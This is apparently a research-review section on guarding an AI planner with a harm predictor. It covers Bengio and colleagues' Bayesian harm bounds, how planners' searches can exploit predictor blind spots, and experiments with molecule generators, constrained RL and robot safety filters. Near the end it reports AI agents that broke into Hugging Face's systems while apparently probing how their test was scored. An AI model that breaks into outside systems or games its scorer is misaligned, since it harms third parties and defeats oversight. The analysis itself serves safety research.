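The critics' standard, a grader good enough for this particular actor, therefore suits the indifferent planner best. The predictor has to be right about the most valuable schedules that this planner can reach, rather than every input an adversary could devise. The company can use this lower standard only if it keeps the screen's verdicts out of the planner's training, and even then the standard rises whenever the planner improves.

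## What a Bayesian bound on harm guarantees

A predictor can be right on average but wrong about the few schedules that save the most. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) seek an estimate that is at least as high as the true risk for any action the planner proposes. Their screen checks each action against several theories of the world and rejects it if any sufficiently credible theory predicts too much harm. This is the Bayesian variant of the screen in the Scientist AI design. The Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence published the paper in 2025.

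### Theories and their weights

A theory τ gives the probability of every possible series of observations and the probability of harm after each action. The screen starts with a prior weight P(τ) for each theory. As observations D come in, Bayes' rule gives each theory a posterior weight P(τ | D) proportional to P(τ) × P(D | τ), which shifts weight towards the theories that made D likely.

The paper compares the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote can go wrong when the right member is in the minority, but if the committee adopts the highest estimate of harm that any member gives, the true risk cannot exceed that estimate. Real theories are not all equally plausible, so the screen also needs a rule for which ones to include.

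Suppose the warehouse's predictor includes three theories of spoilage. The wide swing is the earlier schedule, which runs from −1 to 7 °C. The short chill is a schedule that keeps the store at 3 °C except for one hour at −1 °C each night. All the figures are invented.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Risk of wide swing | Risk of short chill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the average temperature matters | 0.95 | 1% | 1% |
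| Bacterial growth doubles with every 2 °C | 0.04 | 60% | 1% |
| Any frost damages the food | 0.01 | 90% | 40% |

The weighted average of the three predictions for the wide swing is 4.25%. A screen that applies a 5% threshold to this average passes the swing, although two of the theories predict that it will probably ruin the food.

### Two bounds on the true risk

Proposition 3.3 of the paper uses a single cautious theory, τ̃, which is the one with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. For the wide swing, this is the doubling rule, because 0.04 × 60% is more than 0.95 × 1% or 0.01 × 90%. Once the predictor has seen enough observations, the cautious theory predicts at least as much harm as the true theory, τ*. In symbols, there is some number N such that for all t ≥ N:

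P(H = 1 | x, τ*, Z) ≤ P(H = 1 | x, τ̃, Z)

H = 1 means that harm occurs, x is the situation together with the proposed action, and Z is the first t observations. The proof is that, with enough data, the true theory has more weight than any other, so another theory can match or exceed its product of weight and predicted probability of harm only by predicting more harm.

The proposition does not give the value of N. It requires independent observations from one unchanging distribution, and the warehouse's operators break this condition whenever they adjust the settings in response to the previous day's temperatures. It also requires the theories to predict different data. If two theories disagree only about schedules that never occur in the records, such as the wide swing, no amount of such records can tell them apart, and the proof does not apply.

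Proposition 4.5 drops both conditions. The screen ranks the theories by posterior weight and chooses a cutoff, α, between 0 and 1. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The theories it keeps form the credible set. If α is less than δ × P(τ*), where P(τ*) is the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for all times t and all contexts x:

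P(H = 1 | x, τ*, Z) ≤ the highest P(H = 1 | x, τ, Z) of any theory τ in the credible set

The proof shows that the true theory is unlikely ever to lose almost all of its prior weight. If the true theory generates the data, the reciprocal of its weight does not rise on average. Bengio and colleagues compare this reciprocal to a share price. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, an investor could profit on average by buying now and selling at that point, which is impossible if the price does not rise on average. So with at least 95% probability, the true theory always keeps at least a twentieth of its prior weight.

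Suppose the doubling rule is true and has a prior weight of 0.04. For 95% confidence, α must be below 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002. The next table shows the risk each screen would assign to the two schedules.

| Screen | Wide swing | Short chill |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 4.25%, passes | 1.4%, passes |
| Proposition 3.3 | 60%, fails | 1%, passes |
| Proposition 4.5, α = 0.05 | 1%, passes | 1%, passes |
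| Proposition 4.5, α = 0.02 | 60%, fails | 1%, passes |
| Proposition 4.5, α = 0.001 | 90%, fails | 40%, fails |

A cutoff of 0.02 gives the best results here, but with a guarantee of less than 50%. The cutoff of 0.001 meets the 95% condition but makes the screen also reject the harmless short chill.

A weaker result, Proposition 4.3, needs no credible set. Its bound is the highest product of weight and predicted harm, divided by δ × P(τ*). For the wide swing, this gives 0.024/0.002, or 1,200%, which is useless as an upper limit on a probability.

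### Why searching does not break the bound by itself

Proposition 4.5 covers all times and all contexts at once, and a context includes the proposed action. If the true theory is in the credible set, the bound holds for every schedule the planner could propose, including the one that saves the most. The chance that the bound fails stays at 5% whether the planner compares 10 schedules or 10 million. Separate 95% guarantees for each of 10,000 schedules would be much weaker, because 500 of them could fail and the planner might pick one of those.

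In 5% of cases, chance patterns in the data push the true theory out of the credible set. The bound may then fail for many schedules at once, and a planner looking for savings could soon find one of them. More search doesn't change the probability that the true theory is excluded, but it can increase the damage when that happens.

Like the best-of-N bound, this one applies to each action separately. At a true risk of 5% a day, the chance of spoiling food at least once in 30 days is 79%, even if every estimate is exactly right.

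The bound also depends on the context given to the predictor. Suppose that switching the compressors off at midday spoils food on 20% of hot days and never on other days, and that 1 day in 10 is hot. A predictor without a weather forecast would correctly put the risk at 2%. A planner with the forecast may choose the shutdown mainly on hot days, when cooling costs the most and the risk is 20%. The bound is still correct for the information the predictor had, but to protect the food, the predictor needs information about everything that influences the planner's choice.

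### When no theory is right

Both propositions assume that the true theory had some prior weight. If every theory in the warehouse example depends only on the average temperature, the highest estimate for the wide swing will still be about 1%, and the screen will pass it.

A predictor can be highly confident even when it omits the true theory. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a predictor with only two theories, both false, one favouring heads and the other favouring tails to the same degree. Suppose each bias is 70%. After 10,000 tosses, a surplus of 100 heads is quite ordinary, and it gives odds of more than 10³⁶ to 1 for the theory that favours heads. If tails later lead by as much, the odds favour the other theory just as strongly. The weights shift back and forth between the two theories forever.

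The 2026 post *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, written for the online AI and rationality forum LessWrong, mainly criticizes this assumption. It accepts the mathematics but argues that the bound guarantees nothing if the true theory is not among the candidates. It also argues that the safety argument based on the bound is circular. To confirm that the true theory is among the candidates, developers would have to show that the system models the world well enough to predict harm, and the bound was supposed to spare them that work. LessWrong's automatic filter rejected the post under a rule against text written with the help of language models.

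It is right about the theorem. The 2024 paper does say that if the true theory is missing and the data are independent draws, the weight will concentrate on the theories closest to the truth. But "closest" means closest on the data that the predictor observes. In the warehouse, the closest available theory could be the straight line that fits the operators' records, even though it badly underestimates bacterial growth during the wide swing. Convergence to the closest theory therefore supports the predictions for familiar schedules, but not the bound on harm.

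The post goes too far in treating the loss of the guarantee as the loss of all protection. For any one schedule, the inequality holds as long as one credible theory predicts at least as much harm as the true theory. If growth really doubles with every 2 °C, a false theory in which it doubles with every 1.5 °C would still block the wide swing. A false theory is a less reliable substitute when the planner searches widely, because it may predict enough harm for some schedules but too little for others, while the true theory is sufficient for all of them.

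The developers need to know only that the right theory is on the list, not which one it is, so the charge of circularity is also too strong. A food scientist could include dozens of growth curves without knowing which fits this warehouse. But she could not show that the list is complete, since it might omit a hazard nobody has thought of.

One answer is to make the list enormous. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* calls for a "sufficiently broad prior". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, allows causal models of any length in natural language, mathematics and computer code. It argues that this class includes every known scientific model, and it gives exponentially more prior weight to shorter descriptions. The true theory then probably has some prior weight, but perhaps very little. If each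 extra binary digit halves the weight and the true theory takes 100 digits to describe, its prior weight is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. For 95% confidence, the bound in the 2024 paper would then need a cutoff below 4 × 10⁻³².

### Choosing the cutoff

Such a low cutoff would admit many alarming theories. One might be that any schedule the warehouse has never tried will ruin the food. This theory is short, it fits every record, and more records of familiar schedules will never count against it. If the credible set included it, the screen would block every new schedule.

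Nobody can calculate the right cutoff, because it depends on the prior weight of the true theory, and nobody knows which one that is. The true theory may drop out of the set if the cutoff is too high, and the agent does little beyond repeating what the operators already do if it is too low. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless actions, which would remove some of the alarming theories. In the warehouse, an operator could try the short chill on a few pallets, and if the food stayed fresh, the frost theory would lose weight.

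A low cutoff can also help block harm that the predictor's data would miss. Suppose the predictor learns about spoilage from a gas sensor. One theory predicts when food spoils, and another predicts when the sensor reports spoilage. As long as the sensor works, both predict the same data, so the ratio of their weights stays the same as in the prior. If the cutoff is low enough to keep both in the credible set, the screen can block a schedule that would spoil food without setting off the sensor. It can also block one that would disable the sensor, if tampering is a harm under the first theory. This protection may be lost once the sensor has missed some spoiled food, because its reports then favour the theory about the sensor, and the theory about real spoilage may lose most of its weight.

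### Approximating the theories with a neural network

With a realistic number of theories, no computer can work out all the posterior weights. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate them quickly. They warn that approximating the credible set is much harder than approximating the weights. They also list a separate open problem: how to search efficiently for a cautious theory while the system is running.

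Approximation can bring back the problem the theorem removed. Suppose the screen cannot examine every theory, so it draws 100 at random according to their weights and uses the highest estimate of harm among them. In the warehouse, the two theories that predict harm from the wide swing have a combined weight of 0.05, so the screen misses both only 0.6% of the time. But if it draws a fresh sample for every candidate, and the planner proposes 1,000 slightly different swings, the chance that at least one passes is 99.7%. The screen could keep the chance at 0.6% by drawing one sample and using it for the whole batch. This precaution would not help with a network that makes the same mistake about every swing.

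The 2026 paper acknowledges a related gap in its own argument for accuracy. The share of questions that its predictor answers with unjustified confidence approaches zero as computation grows, but some such answers may remain after any finite amount of training. A safety margin covers small errors, but not a rare error large enough to make a dangerous schedule look safe. If such errors affect 1 question in 10,000, a planner that checks 10,000 schedules will meet about one on average.

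Bengio argues that more computing power should bring the estimates closer to the exact posterior weights, even without unlimited data, so that safety could improve as AI becomes more powerful. But more computing power also lets the planner compare more schedules. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly the network's worst errors shrink, which the theorems do not cover.

The last open problem listed in the 2024 paper is how developers can ensure that the agent proposing actions "has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator". A search can also reach these loopholes without having learned to look for them, if the harmful schedules that the estimator misses are also the ones that save the most.

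### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their screens in a small game where they could calculate every posterior weight exactly. The game is a bandit, a set of slot-machine arms with unknown average payoffs. It has 10 arms, each with a known 10-digit code of zeros and ones. A hidden code of the same length determines the payoffs. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where its code and the hidden code both have a one, and each reward also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden codes corresponds to a theory, and all the theories start with equal weight.

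The agent chooses arms at random but favours those with higher expected rewards. If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the bandit explodes and the game ends. The limit is roughly the average reward that the best arm would pay in a typical game. High rewards therefore cause the harm, much as large savings do in case B. The game is meant to model situations where profit conflicts with safety.

They ran 10,000 games of at most 25 steps with each screen, at several thresholds for the acceptable risk per step. A game also ended if the screen rejected every arm.

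| Screen | Estimate of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True theory | The hidden code's own prediction | Almost no explosions at strict thresholds, many at a threshold of 10% |
| Posterior average | Weighted average over all codes | No explosions at strict thresholds, frequent ones at looser thresholds, and generally less reward than with the true theory |
| Proposition 3.3 | The code with the highest product of weight and harm | Very cautious, although the game breaks the proposition's assumptions |
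| Proposition 4.5 | The highest prediction in the credible set | Depends strongly on α |

With α close to 0, the screen based on Proposition 4.5 rejected almost every arm, so the agent rarely exploded and earned little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few arms, and explosions were frequent. Taking more risk increased reward up to a point, but at the 10% threshold, early explosions eventually lost more reward than the risky arms added. For intermediate values of α, the screen did slightly better than the posterior average in some cases and slightly worse in others.

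Some of the explosions under the posterior average happened because the limit applies to single steps, not because of the averaging. The screen that used the true theory also failed often at the 10% threshold, since a 10% risk at each of 25 steps adds up to a 93% chance of an explosion.

In a separate test of the bound, an agent chose arms entirely at random, with no screen and no explosions. The test measured how often the highest prediction in the credible set was at least as high as the true risk. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a 50% chance of exploding, a large α usually led to an underestimate. The good overall record came from the less dangerous arms. An arm with a 50% risk has an average reward equal to the limit, so it is also among the most valuable. An agent seeking reward would therefore run into underestimates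 that a developer checking randomly chosen arms would have missed.

The bound is easier to satisfy in this game than in practice, because the true theory is always on the list and the calculations are exact. Even so, to guarantee the bound with 95% confidence, α would have to be below 1 in 20,000, since each code has a prior weight of 1 in 1,024. The agent also applies little search pressure, as it picks among 10 arms and often takes one that is not the best. The experiment shows how the screens behave when value and harm rise together, but not how they would behave with a planner that compares thousands of actions.

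### A bound on how often training produces a dangerous predictor

The 2026 paper instead addresses how likely training is to produce a predictor that works against its users. It defines a predictor as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of some specified harm by more than a fixed amount, compared with never releasing a prediction. The paper measures this increase under the exact posterior, not in the real world.

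To bound the probability, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss, meaning a similar overall distance from the exact posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training begins. Let C be the largest factor by which training raises that share within a band. At every step of training:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

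If R were 1 in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most 1 in a billion. The proof only adds up the bands, so the argument depends on the reasons for thinking that R and C are small. R should be small because the harms in question require many errors that fit together, while a predictor answers an enormous number of questions and can be wrong in countless ways that don't fit together. C should be small because training doesn't reward a predictor for the effects of its answers. According to the paper, nobody can directly compute either number, and the argument for a small R can fail if the errors that matter for harm barely affect the training loss.

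Even a perfect copy of the posterior might not be safe enough. The guardrail checks one release at a time, and the risks from many individually acceptable releases could add up. Suppose the risk of some harm starts at 1%, and each of 10 actions raises its log-odds by 0.5, which is under the guardrail's limit. After all 10, the risk is about 60%. The paper therefore treats the safety of the whole sequence as a separate assumption, which developers must check for each use. It suggests dividing a total risk budget among the releases.

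The theorem does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, such as the false estimate for the wide swing in the warehouse. It also does not cover the safety of agents built on top of the predictor, such as the two-part design.

### Could a planner supply the missing coordination?

The argument for a small R depends on errors rarely fitting together. But a planner chooses which of the predictor's errors affect the outcome, so it might build a harmful sequence from unrelated errors. This is an inference from the theorem's assumptions, and the 2026 paper neither makes nor tests it.

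Suppose a harm requires 10 wrong approvals in a row, and a predictor has a 1% chance of wrongly approving any given dangerous action, independently of the others. If the harm requires 10 particular actions, only 1 predictor in 10²⁰ would approve them all. But if any of 500 actions would work at each step, 94% of predictors would approve at least one at every step. Most predictors would then approve some route to the harm, even with no hidden aim and only random errors.

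The planner may not take an open route. Suppose the route has ten steps, and at each step 1 in 100 of the approved actions leads further along it and is worth the same as the others. A planner that chooses only by value would follow the route to its end with probability 10⁻²⁰. It is likely to do so only if the harmful actions are also among the most valuable at nearly every step. This is plausible for an agent that saves money by letting a store get gradually warmer, but much less plausible for one that would have to disable its own monitoring to cause the harm, if disabling it saves nothing.

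The assumption of independent errors matters too. If all of a predictor's errors come from one mistake, such as treating only the average temperature as relevant, predictors without that mistake may leave no route open. A predictor that is given the earlier actions may also predict a higher probability of harm as the danger builds up, so each further step requires a larger error.

Coordination hardly matters for harms that take a single step. One wrong approval of the wide swing is enough to spoil the food, and the planner only has to find it.

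Bengio and colleagues suggest testing their claim that dangerous predictors are rare by searching for them among predictors with similar training loss. Finding many would refute the claim, though a search that found none would not prove it. Developers could test the inference about planners in the same way, by training many predictors from different random starting points, attaching the same planner to each, and counting how many let it complete a harmful sequence in simulation.

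## What experiments and incidents show

A direct test of the two-part design would need a screen that uses the harm predictor, a planner that searches for task value without any information about that predictor, and a measurement of true harm that depends on neither model. It would also run the planner at several levels of search pressure. No study described here does all of this. Chemists have measured what happens when a search maximizes a learned score, which is a different rule from screening. Robotics researchers have measured harm among plans that passed a learned check, but in small simulated worlds.

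### Molecule design

Drug researchers often pair a program that generates molecules with a model that scores them, for instance by the chance that a molecule acts on a particular protein. The generator corresponds to the planner, but it maximizes the model's score directly. It therefore resembles the warehouse planner ranking schedules by estimated savings, including any errors in those estimates.

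Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, examined whether the molecules that score highest in such a search are promising or merely overrated by one model. They used three public datasets of molecules tested against the proteins EGFR, JAK2 and DRD2. They split each in half and trained three models of the same type. The optimization model learned from the first half and supplied the score that the generators maximized. The model control learned from the same half but with a different random seed, and the data control learned from the other half. The two controls did not guide the search and only scored the molecules it produced.

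All three models were random forests, which score a molecule by the share of their decision trees that classify it as active. Three generators searched for high scores: a genetic algorithm that mutates and recombines molecules, a neural network that writes molecules as text, and a swarm method that moves through a compressed map of chemical structures. During the searches, the optimization score rose, while the control scores ended up lower than it on average and some fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting quirks of the optimization model or of the half of the data used to train it.

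The controls are a useful check, but they are models, not laboratory tests. If a molecule has a high optimization score and a low control score, the two models disagree, and the scores alone can't establish which is right.

In *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) measured how much the optimization model and the data control disagree without any search. They held out a tenth of each dataset, trained the models on the rest, and compared the models' scores on the held-out molecules. Because few of these molecules had high scores, they enlarged the test set tenfold with close chemical variants. Among the molecules with the highest optimization scores, the two models' scores already differed by about 0.3 on average. On EGFR, molecules that the optimization model scored between 0.5 and 0.6 scored below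 0.2 with the data control.

The datasets were small. The EGFR set had 842 molecules, of which 40 were active, so after the split each model learned from about 18 active molecules. A new molecule that resembles one of the 18 in one model's training data can get a high score from that model and a low score from the other. Consistent with this explanation, the highest-scoring test molecules for EGFR and DRD2 were more similar to the half of the data used to train the optimization model.

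The EGFR figures also give a rough idea of how far to trust a high score. About 5% of the molecules are active. If the average score is therefore 0.05, a molecule that scores 0.55 is 0.5 above average, but its control score is less than 0.15 above average, so less than 30% of the excess carries over to the second model. If the two models' errors are independent and equally large, Smith and Winkler's correction would weight the score by that same percentage. Mistakes common to both halves of the data would make even this weight too high, because the control scores repeat them.

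Langevin and colleagues then tested whether searching had made the disagreement worse. For each generated molecule, they drew control scores from test molecules with similar optimization scores, which gave the range to expect if the search only found high scorers. The generated molecules' control scores did not fall below that range, so the models' existing disagreement was enough to explain the gap. They add that the generators may still exploit biases. The method is also weakest at the highest optimization scores, where it matters most, because very few test molecules score that high and there are no comparisons for generated molecules that score above them all.

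In a second experiment, the researchers built two tasks in which the models agreed about ordinary molecules. For the protein ALDH1, they paired similar molecules and put one from each pair in each half of the data. For JAK2, they made the forests less sensitive to single examples by using more trees and requiring at least three molecules at the end of each branch. They also started the generators from the test molecules instead of a random selection from a large database. This time the control scores stayed close to the optimization score throughout the search.

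The second experiment is weaker evidence for the generators than it may seem, because it changed both the models' agreement and the starting molecules, and either could explain the improvement. The pairing also made the two halves of the ALDH1 data nearly interchangeable, so the data control is a less independent check. A search could exploit a mistake that both models share without making their scores diverge.

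Some of the ALDH1 molecules had flaws that none of the models scored. The text-writing network produced repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains with sulphur–sulphur bonds, which Langevin and colleagues describe as very unlike drugs. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules*, a perspective on generative drug design, describes how such defects can even raise a score. A docking score estimates how well a molecule binds to a protein. A generator can raise it by adding long, flexible chains that touch the protein in more places, although these chains make the molecule harder to manufacture and less able to cross membranes.

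The exchange between the two groups shows that picking the top scores of an unreliable model is enough to produce a large gap between optimization and control scores, so the gap is not by itself evidence that the generator exploits the model's flaws. Langevin and colleagues attribute the gap to the predictive models rather than the generators, but this makes little difference to a chemist choosing a molecule, because the top-scoring one is still likely to be worse than its score suggests.

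The models in the dispute had roughly equal accuracy by the usual summary measure, which hid their disagreement about the most promising molecules. Comparing them only on high-scoring molecules revealed it before any search began. For the warehouse, this suggests checking the schedules with the largest savings separately, if the test set contains any. Neither study shows what happens when a search goes beyond the range of the test set.

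Yoshizawa and colleagues tested a search that had to stay near the training data. In *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (2025), they designed possible cancer drugs that block EGFR. Separate models predicted each molecule's activity against EGFR, its stability in the body and its ability to cross membranes. The reward combined the three predictions, but it dropped to zero if the molecule was too unlike the training data for any of the three models. They measured likeness by Tanimoto similarity, which compares two molecules' structural features on a scale from 0 to 1. A molecule had to reach 0.66 with at least one molecule in the activity data, 0.55 with one in the stability data and 0.43 with one in the membrane-crossing data.

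With these limits, the predicted properties still improved, and several designs had a predicted potency that only strong inhibitors reach. Many of the designs shown contained quinazoline, a ring structure typical of known EGFR drugs. Without the limits, the predictions also improved, but the molecules moved far from the training data. This supports one step in the argument about unfamiliar actions, that a search that optimizes only for predicted value can move away from the training data without any instruction to do so.

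The unfamiliar molecules were not necessarily worse, because low similarity makes a prediction doubtful but does not show that the molecule is inactive. The study's best external check is that the restricted search produced an approved drug, even though the researchers had removed approved EGFR inhibitors from the training data. This shows that the search could still find a good molecule within its limits, but not what share of designs would fail in a laboratory.

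The restricted search works like the warehouse's rule, in that a candidate's value counts only if the candidate passes a check. But this check is for unfamiliarity, and it screens out doubtful predictions of value instead of harmful effects. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* (2026), a review, lists reward exploitation as a remaining risk for generators trained by reinforcement learning on a score the user chooses. The score's errors should do less damage when chemists only use it to rank finished molecules, because the generator has not adapted to those errors. So the molecule studies probably overstate the risk for a predictor that only screens, although case C shows that screening can also fail badly if value and error are linked.

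### Constrained reinforcement learning

Constrained reinforcement learning deals with harm more directly. An agent learns by trial and error to maximize reward while keeping its total costs, such as collisions or time spent above a speed limit, under a set limit. A model called the cost critic estimates the future cost of each action, so it works as a harm predictor, and the limit on total costs works somewhat like a screen.

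Agents trained this way often break the limit during training. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trace many of these violations to critics that underestimate cost. They examined two established methods, CPO and PID Lagrangian. CPO restricts each update so that the new policy stays close to the old one and within an approximate cost limit. PID Lagrangian adds a penalty for cost and adjusts its size as the agent goes over or under the limit. To find the true cost, the researchers ran the current policy for 1,000 simulated episodes and averaged the results. In several environments, both methods' critics consistently estimated costs well below this average.

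The researchers explain the bias in the same way as the optimizer's curse. When an agent is over the limit, its training pushes it towards actions with low estimated costs, and some of those estimates are low by mistake. Suppose ten actions each have a true future cost of 30, the limit is 25, and the critic's errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 5. The lowest of the ten estimates averages 22.3, so the agent appears to have found an action within the limit even though all ten are over it.

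The bias can also build up over time. A critic usually learns to estimate an action's harm partly from its own estimate for the next situation. If the later estimate is too low, the earlier one becomes too low as well, even if the critic recorded the immediate harm correctly.

For methods like CPO and PID Lagrangian, the theoretical argument is weaker than this example. It assumes that the critic's estimate starts no higher than the true cost on average, then shows that small policy updates preserve the underestimate. The measurements therefore matter more than the proof, but they could have other explanations. The critic's estimates may start near zero while real costs are positive, or the critic may lag behind a policy that is becoming more dangerous. A lagging critic would underestimate costs even if the agent's choices had nothing to do with the critic's errors.

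Gao, Ding and colleagues make the claim closest to the warehouse problem. They argue that when the critic underestimates harm, rewarding but unsafe actions look safe and the agent chooses them. They measured the critic's error for various states, but not whether the error was larger for more rewarding actions. So although the systems that underestimated harm also had frequent violations, the results don't show that the search for reward led the agent to the underestimates.

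When the researchers raised the critic's estimates near situations that had previously been unsafe, the estimates came close to the true values and violations fell. This strengthens the case that underestimation caused the violations, though the change also made the agent more cautious where caution was useful.

These experiments test predicted harm, but they do not isolate an indifferent search, because the agent trains on the critic's estimates and sometimes directly minimizes them. This is closer to learned exploitation.

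### Robots that plan with learned models

A robot can also plan with a world model, a learned simulation that predicts the result of each possible action. A safety filter checks the predicted result and intervenes if it looks dangerous. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied such filters in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, with tests that included a real robot arm. They warn that a filter built on a world model can confidently classify an unfamiliar, risky situation as safe. It may miss new hazards and even fail to prevent known ones. This supports the claim that predictors err on unfamiliar actions, but something other than the planner's search for value may lead the robot into such a situation.

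*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the two-part design. A simulated robot with two controls, forward force and turning, had to reach a series of goals. The easier course had eight hazard zones, and the harder one had ten, plus ten vases that the robot must not touch. Each episode lasted up to 1,000 steps but ended at the first violation.

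The harm predictor was a network that estimated the distance to the nearest hazard. In the main tests, each plan covered the next 10 steps. A plan passed if the predicted distance, minus a safety margin, never shrank too quickly. Two standard planners, MPPI and CEM, generated thousands of random action sequences and ranked those that passed this test above those that failed. They ranked the passing sequences by predicted return, which measured progress towards the goals. After each round they drew new sequences similar to the best ones, for six rounds in total. The simulator recorded whether the robot hit anything, so the measure of harm did not depend on the learned models.

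Younger's own planner started from a small sampled plan and improved it using gradients, which indicate how a small change in each action would alter the predicted return and the predicted distance. This gave it more detailed information about the harm predictor than MPPI or CEM had. If such information makes a planner better at finding the predictor's errors, this planner should have caused more harm.

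The planner that used gradients from a sampled starting plan didn't clearly exploit the predictor's errors more than MPPI or CEM did. In the main comparison, where all three had about the same computing time, 21% of its episodes ended in a violation, against 25% for each of the others. Across all six world models with the same planning horizon, the difference was less than one percentage point in either direction. A version that used gradients without a sampled starting plan did much worse, at 58%, but it also began from poorer plans, so exploitation alone can't explain its failures.

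#### How often a passing plan led to harm

The learned check was informative when the safety margin was at least 0.1 metres. A violation followed within 10 steps of a passing plan about once in 2,000 steps for most of the planners, and within 10 steps of a failing plan about once in 30. Between 93% and 98% of each planner's violations came after a recent plan had failed the check. The robot had no safe default, so it carried out a failing plan when it found no passing one. Most of the harm therefore came from acting on plans that had failed the check, which the warehouse agent would not do.

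Only the violations without a recent warning resemble the wide swing. The two sampling planners had 11 such violations in 1,440 episodes when they drew 512 sequences per round. With 128 times as many sequences, they had 20 in the same number of episodes. If the extra search made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time, so the increase may be due to chance. Even if it is real, it is far below the hundredfold growth possible when a blind spot contains the most valuable plans.

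However, the world was simple. With only two controls, a few thousand sequences may already include most of the useful plans, and drawing many more would then add little. The data also contained unusually many accidents. On the harder course, only 329 of the 3,442 recorded runs lasted to the end without a violation. The predictor was therefore trained on thousands of violations, whereas the warehouse's records contain few examples of spoiled food.

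In the same study, Younger calls a plan certified if the gradient method has converged and the plan passes the check at every step. The table shows less reassuring results for the combined planner, with no margin and with a large one, in 30 episodes per row.

| Course | Safety margin | Steps with a certified plan | Episodes that ended in a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | None | 97% | 57% |
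| Easier | 0.5 m | 58% | 7% |
| Harder | None | 81% | 37% |
| Harder | 0.5 m | 61% | 43% |

On the easier course with no margin, nearly every plan passed, but 17 of the 30 episodes ended in a violation. The predictor need not have been very inaccurate, because a constant risk of about 1 in 1,200 per step would produce that many failures over 1,000 steps. Searching for a fast route to the goal can lead a planner close to the edge of a hazard, where a small error is enough to cause contact. The warehouse agent's search can similarly lead it to schedules just under its risk ceiling.

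A margin fixed this on the easier course, but on the harder course the size of the margin mattered. Violations fell to 13% with a margin of 0.1 or 0.2 metres and rose to 43% at 0.5 metres. With the 0.5 metre margin, the planner settled on a plan that still failed the check on about a quarter of the steps, which suggests that no acceptable plan was nearby. The robot then had to act on that plan anyway. An agent screened with a strict threshold therefore needs a safe default for when every plan is rejected, because without one, rejecting everything may be as dangerous as approving too much.

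#### Optimism about return

Younger also tested whether the combined planner exploited errors in predicted return. For each plan the robot carried out, he compared the predicted return with the return it received. Every planner overestimated the return, by 2.05 to 2.19 with 10-step plans and by 2.41 to 2.56 with 30-step plans. The combined planner's overestimates were not larger than those of MPPI or CEM by a statistically significant amount, so there was no sign that it exploited the model more than these sampling methods did.

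This is evidence against the worry that gradients would make a planner much better at finding the model's errors. It is only weak evidence about whether search exploits the model at all, because every planner in the comparison searched for a high return. Much of the optimism also came from the value model's training. The model had learned to predict the better outcomes in the data, so it would give high estimates even for plans that no search had selected. A comparison with randomly chosen plans would separate this optimism from the effect of selection.

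The optimism is also about return rather than harm. Two planners could overestimate their progress equally while one drove much closer to hazards that the predictor had missed. The contact records measure harm directly, but they don't compare plans of different predicted value. We therefore can't tell whether the plans with the highest predicted value among those that passed were also the most likely to end in contact.

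### An incident with language-model agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An independent investigation published in August by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test would score them. They apparently did not aim to damage Hugging Face.

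The incident suggests that agents can cause serious harm while pursuing a task, without aiming to hurt the victim. An agent optimizing for a good score may find that outside systems hold useful information, and breaking into them is then a step towards the goal. This fits the argument that one action can have both large benefits and large side effects. Gaining access to new information may help with the task precisely because someone else was supposed to control that information.

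The agents' apparent interest in the scorer, the part of the test that judges their success, fits less well with an indifferent search. It is closer to gaming a measure than to pursuing a task without knowing how the task is checked. The scorer was also not a harm predictor, so trying to understand it is not evidence that the agents were trying to get harmful actions past a screen.

METR did not measure any harm predictor's error rate, so the investigation can't show whether a predictor would have rated the break-in as dangerous, or whether the agents would have found another harmful action that it rated as safe. A predictor of ordinary quality might well recognize an attack on another company's servers. If so, the two-part design would have prevented the break-in, and the incident would be an argument for adding a predictor as a screen.

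We also can't estimate from a single incident how often task pursuit leads to this kind of harm. We would need to know how many comparable tests ended without it and how many harmful actions went unnoticed. The agents were being tested for hacking ability, so harmful actions were probably much more available to them than they would be to an agent that manages a warehouse.

### How strong the evidence is

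The table compares the studies by the role of the predictor and by the check on its errors.

| Evidence | What the predictor does | Independent check | Does it test screened harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renz and colleagues; Langevin and colleagues | Supplies the score that the search maximizes | Other models trained on similar data | No |
| Yoshizawa and colleagues | Supplies the score, while a separate rule rejects unfamiliar molecules | Similarity to known molecules, and a rediscovered drug | No, it screens for familiarity |
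| Gao, Ding and colleagues | Estimates cost for an agent that trains on the estimates | Average cost over 1,000 simulated episodes | Partly |
| Seo and colleagues | Filters a robot's actions | Simulated and real robot tests | Yes, with a focus on unfamiliar situations |
| Younger | Checks each plan's predicted distance from hazards | Contacts in a simulator | Yes |
| Hugging Face incident | No predictor measured | A real break-in | No |

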